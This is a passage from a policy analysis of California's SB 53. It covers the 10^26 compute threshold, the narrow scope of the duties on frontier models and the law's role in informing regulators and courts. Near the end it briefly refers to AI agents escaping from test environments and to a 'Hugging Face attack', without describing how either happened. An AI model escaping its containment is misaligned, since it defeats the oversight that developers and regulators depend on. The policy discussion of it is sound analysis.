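The Act adds the computing operations used in the original training run to those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations in its first stage and 4 × 10^25 in its second has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and counts as a frontier model, although neither stage would qualify alone. McCandlish clarified that the figure in Anthropic's statement includes the later stages, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post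 on the forum LessWrong. Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall below the threshold by the Act's method. If the figure had left out the later stages, many of Anthropic's models might still have been over the threshold.

Anthropic itself probably remains covered, because one frontier model is enough and "most" leaves room for its largest models to be above the line. But the duties attach to particular models:

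- The framework has to apply only to the developer's frontier models.
- The developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- It must report critical safety incidents only if they involve a frontier model. The Act encourages reports about other models but doesn't require them.

A developer could therefore release a very capable model with no framework covering it and no report, and still comply fully. The whistleblower rules are broader, since an employee can report a catastrophic danger from any of the developer's general-purpose models.

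The gap will grow if nobody updates the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 about four and a half years from now. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, so the real pace may well be faster.

Counting compute is a reasonable choice because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while a capability test gives an answer only afterwards and invites arguments about the test. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", but they also want governments to be able to replace the measure if it stops working. Another weakness of compute is that AI companies usually keep their totals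 secret, so a watchdog may not know whether a missing report is a violation.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The revenue test would still exempt small companies. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it thinks it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, though it also lets Anthropic advertise its efficiency. A lower threshold would only be a temporary fix. A more durable rule would keep compute as the simple test and also include any model that performs about as well as the developer's covered models.

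McCandlish also said that relying on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Lowering the threshold alone would not have brought the attack under regulation, because it caused no death or injury.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The Act requires the department to consider whether outsiders can verify which models qualify. It can only advise, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

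### Informing governments and courts

A defender of SB 53 could accept most of these criticisms and reply that the law exists mainly to inform governments and courts. The California Report, which Bommasani and colleagues wrote at Newsom's request, makes a similar argument. They don't endorse any particular bill, but they argue that the evidence on AI risk is thin, that developers hold much of it, and that good policy should therefore produce more evidence. Under their approach, which they call "trust but verify", developers would publish what they know, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would help the state check it. The state could then write better rules, or find that it already has the powers it needs.

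*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group that includes several contributors to the California Report, applies the idea to SB 53. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by collecting evidence while leaving companies some freedom to choose their methods.

Climate reporting offers some evidence that disclosure can help regulators write later rules. Saeri and colleagues point out that the reports published under the TCFD gave regulators a common vocabulary and framework, which later became part of international standards. That is a benefit even if the reports themselves changed little. But better information doesn't guarantee better policy, and the EU cut back the CSRD after one full round of reports.

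The defence also makes vague frameworks more damaging, because an official can't learn much from one that would fit any developer. Reason Foundation, which likes the law's narrow scope, worries that the quarterly summaries of internal risk could become a box-ticking exercise unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them and shares its findings.

Unlike the effect on catastrophes, this claim can be tested fairly soon. The best test would be to check what the state knew before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's early summaries of internal risk mentioned agents escaping from test environments, the state was getting useful information through the confidential channel, and the next question is why nobody acted on it. If the summaries didn't mention this, the state was relying on a channel that left out the year's most important problem. The public can't see the summaries, so the legislature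 would have to ask about them.

The office's first annual report, due from January 2027, will be another test of whether SB 53 produces new evidence. The law will have done so if the report describes kinds of incident that the press had not already covered. A nearly empty report would be harder to interpret, because the law defines an incident so narrowly.

California's suit against OpenAI could show how courts will treat published safety commitments. If the judge treats them as a standard that a developer has to meet, frameworks could matter a great deal even if no one outside the courtroom reads them. A ruling that the commitments are too vague to enforce would show other developers that vague commitments may not bind them.
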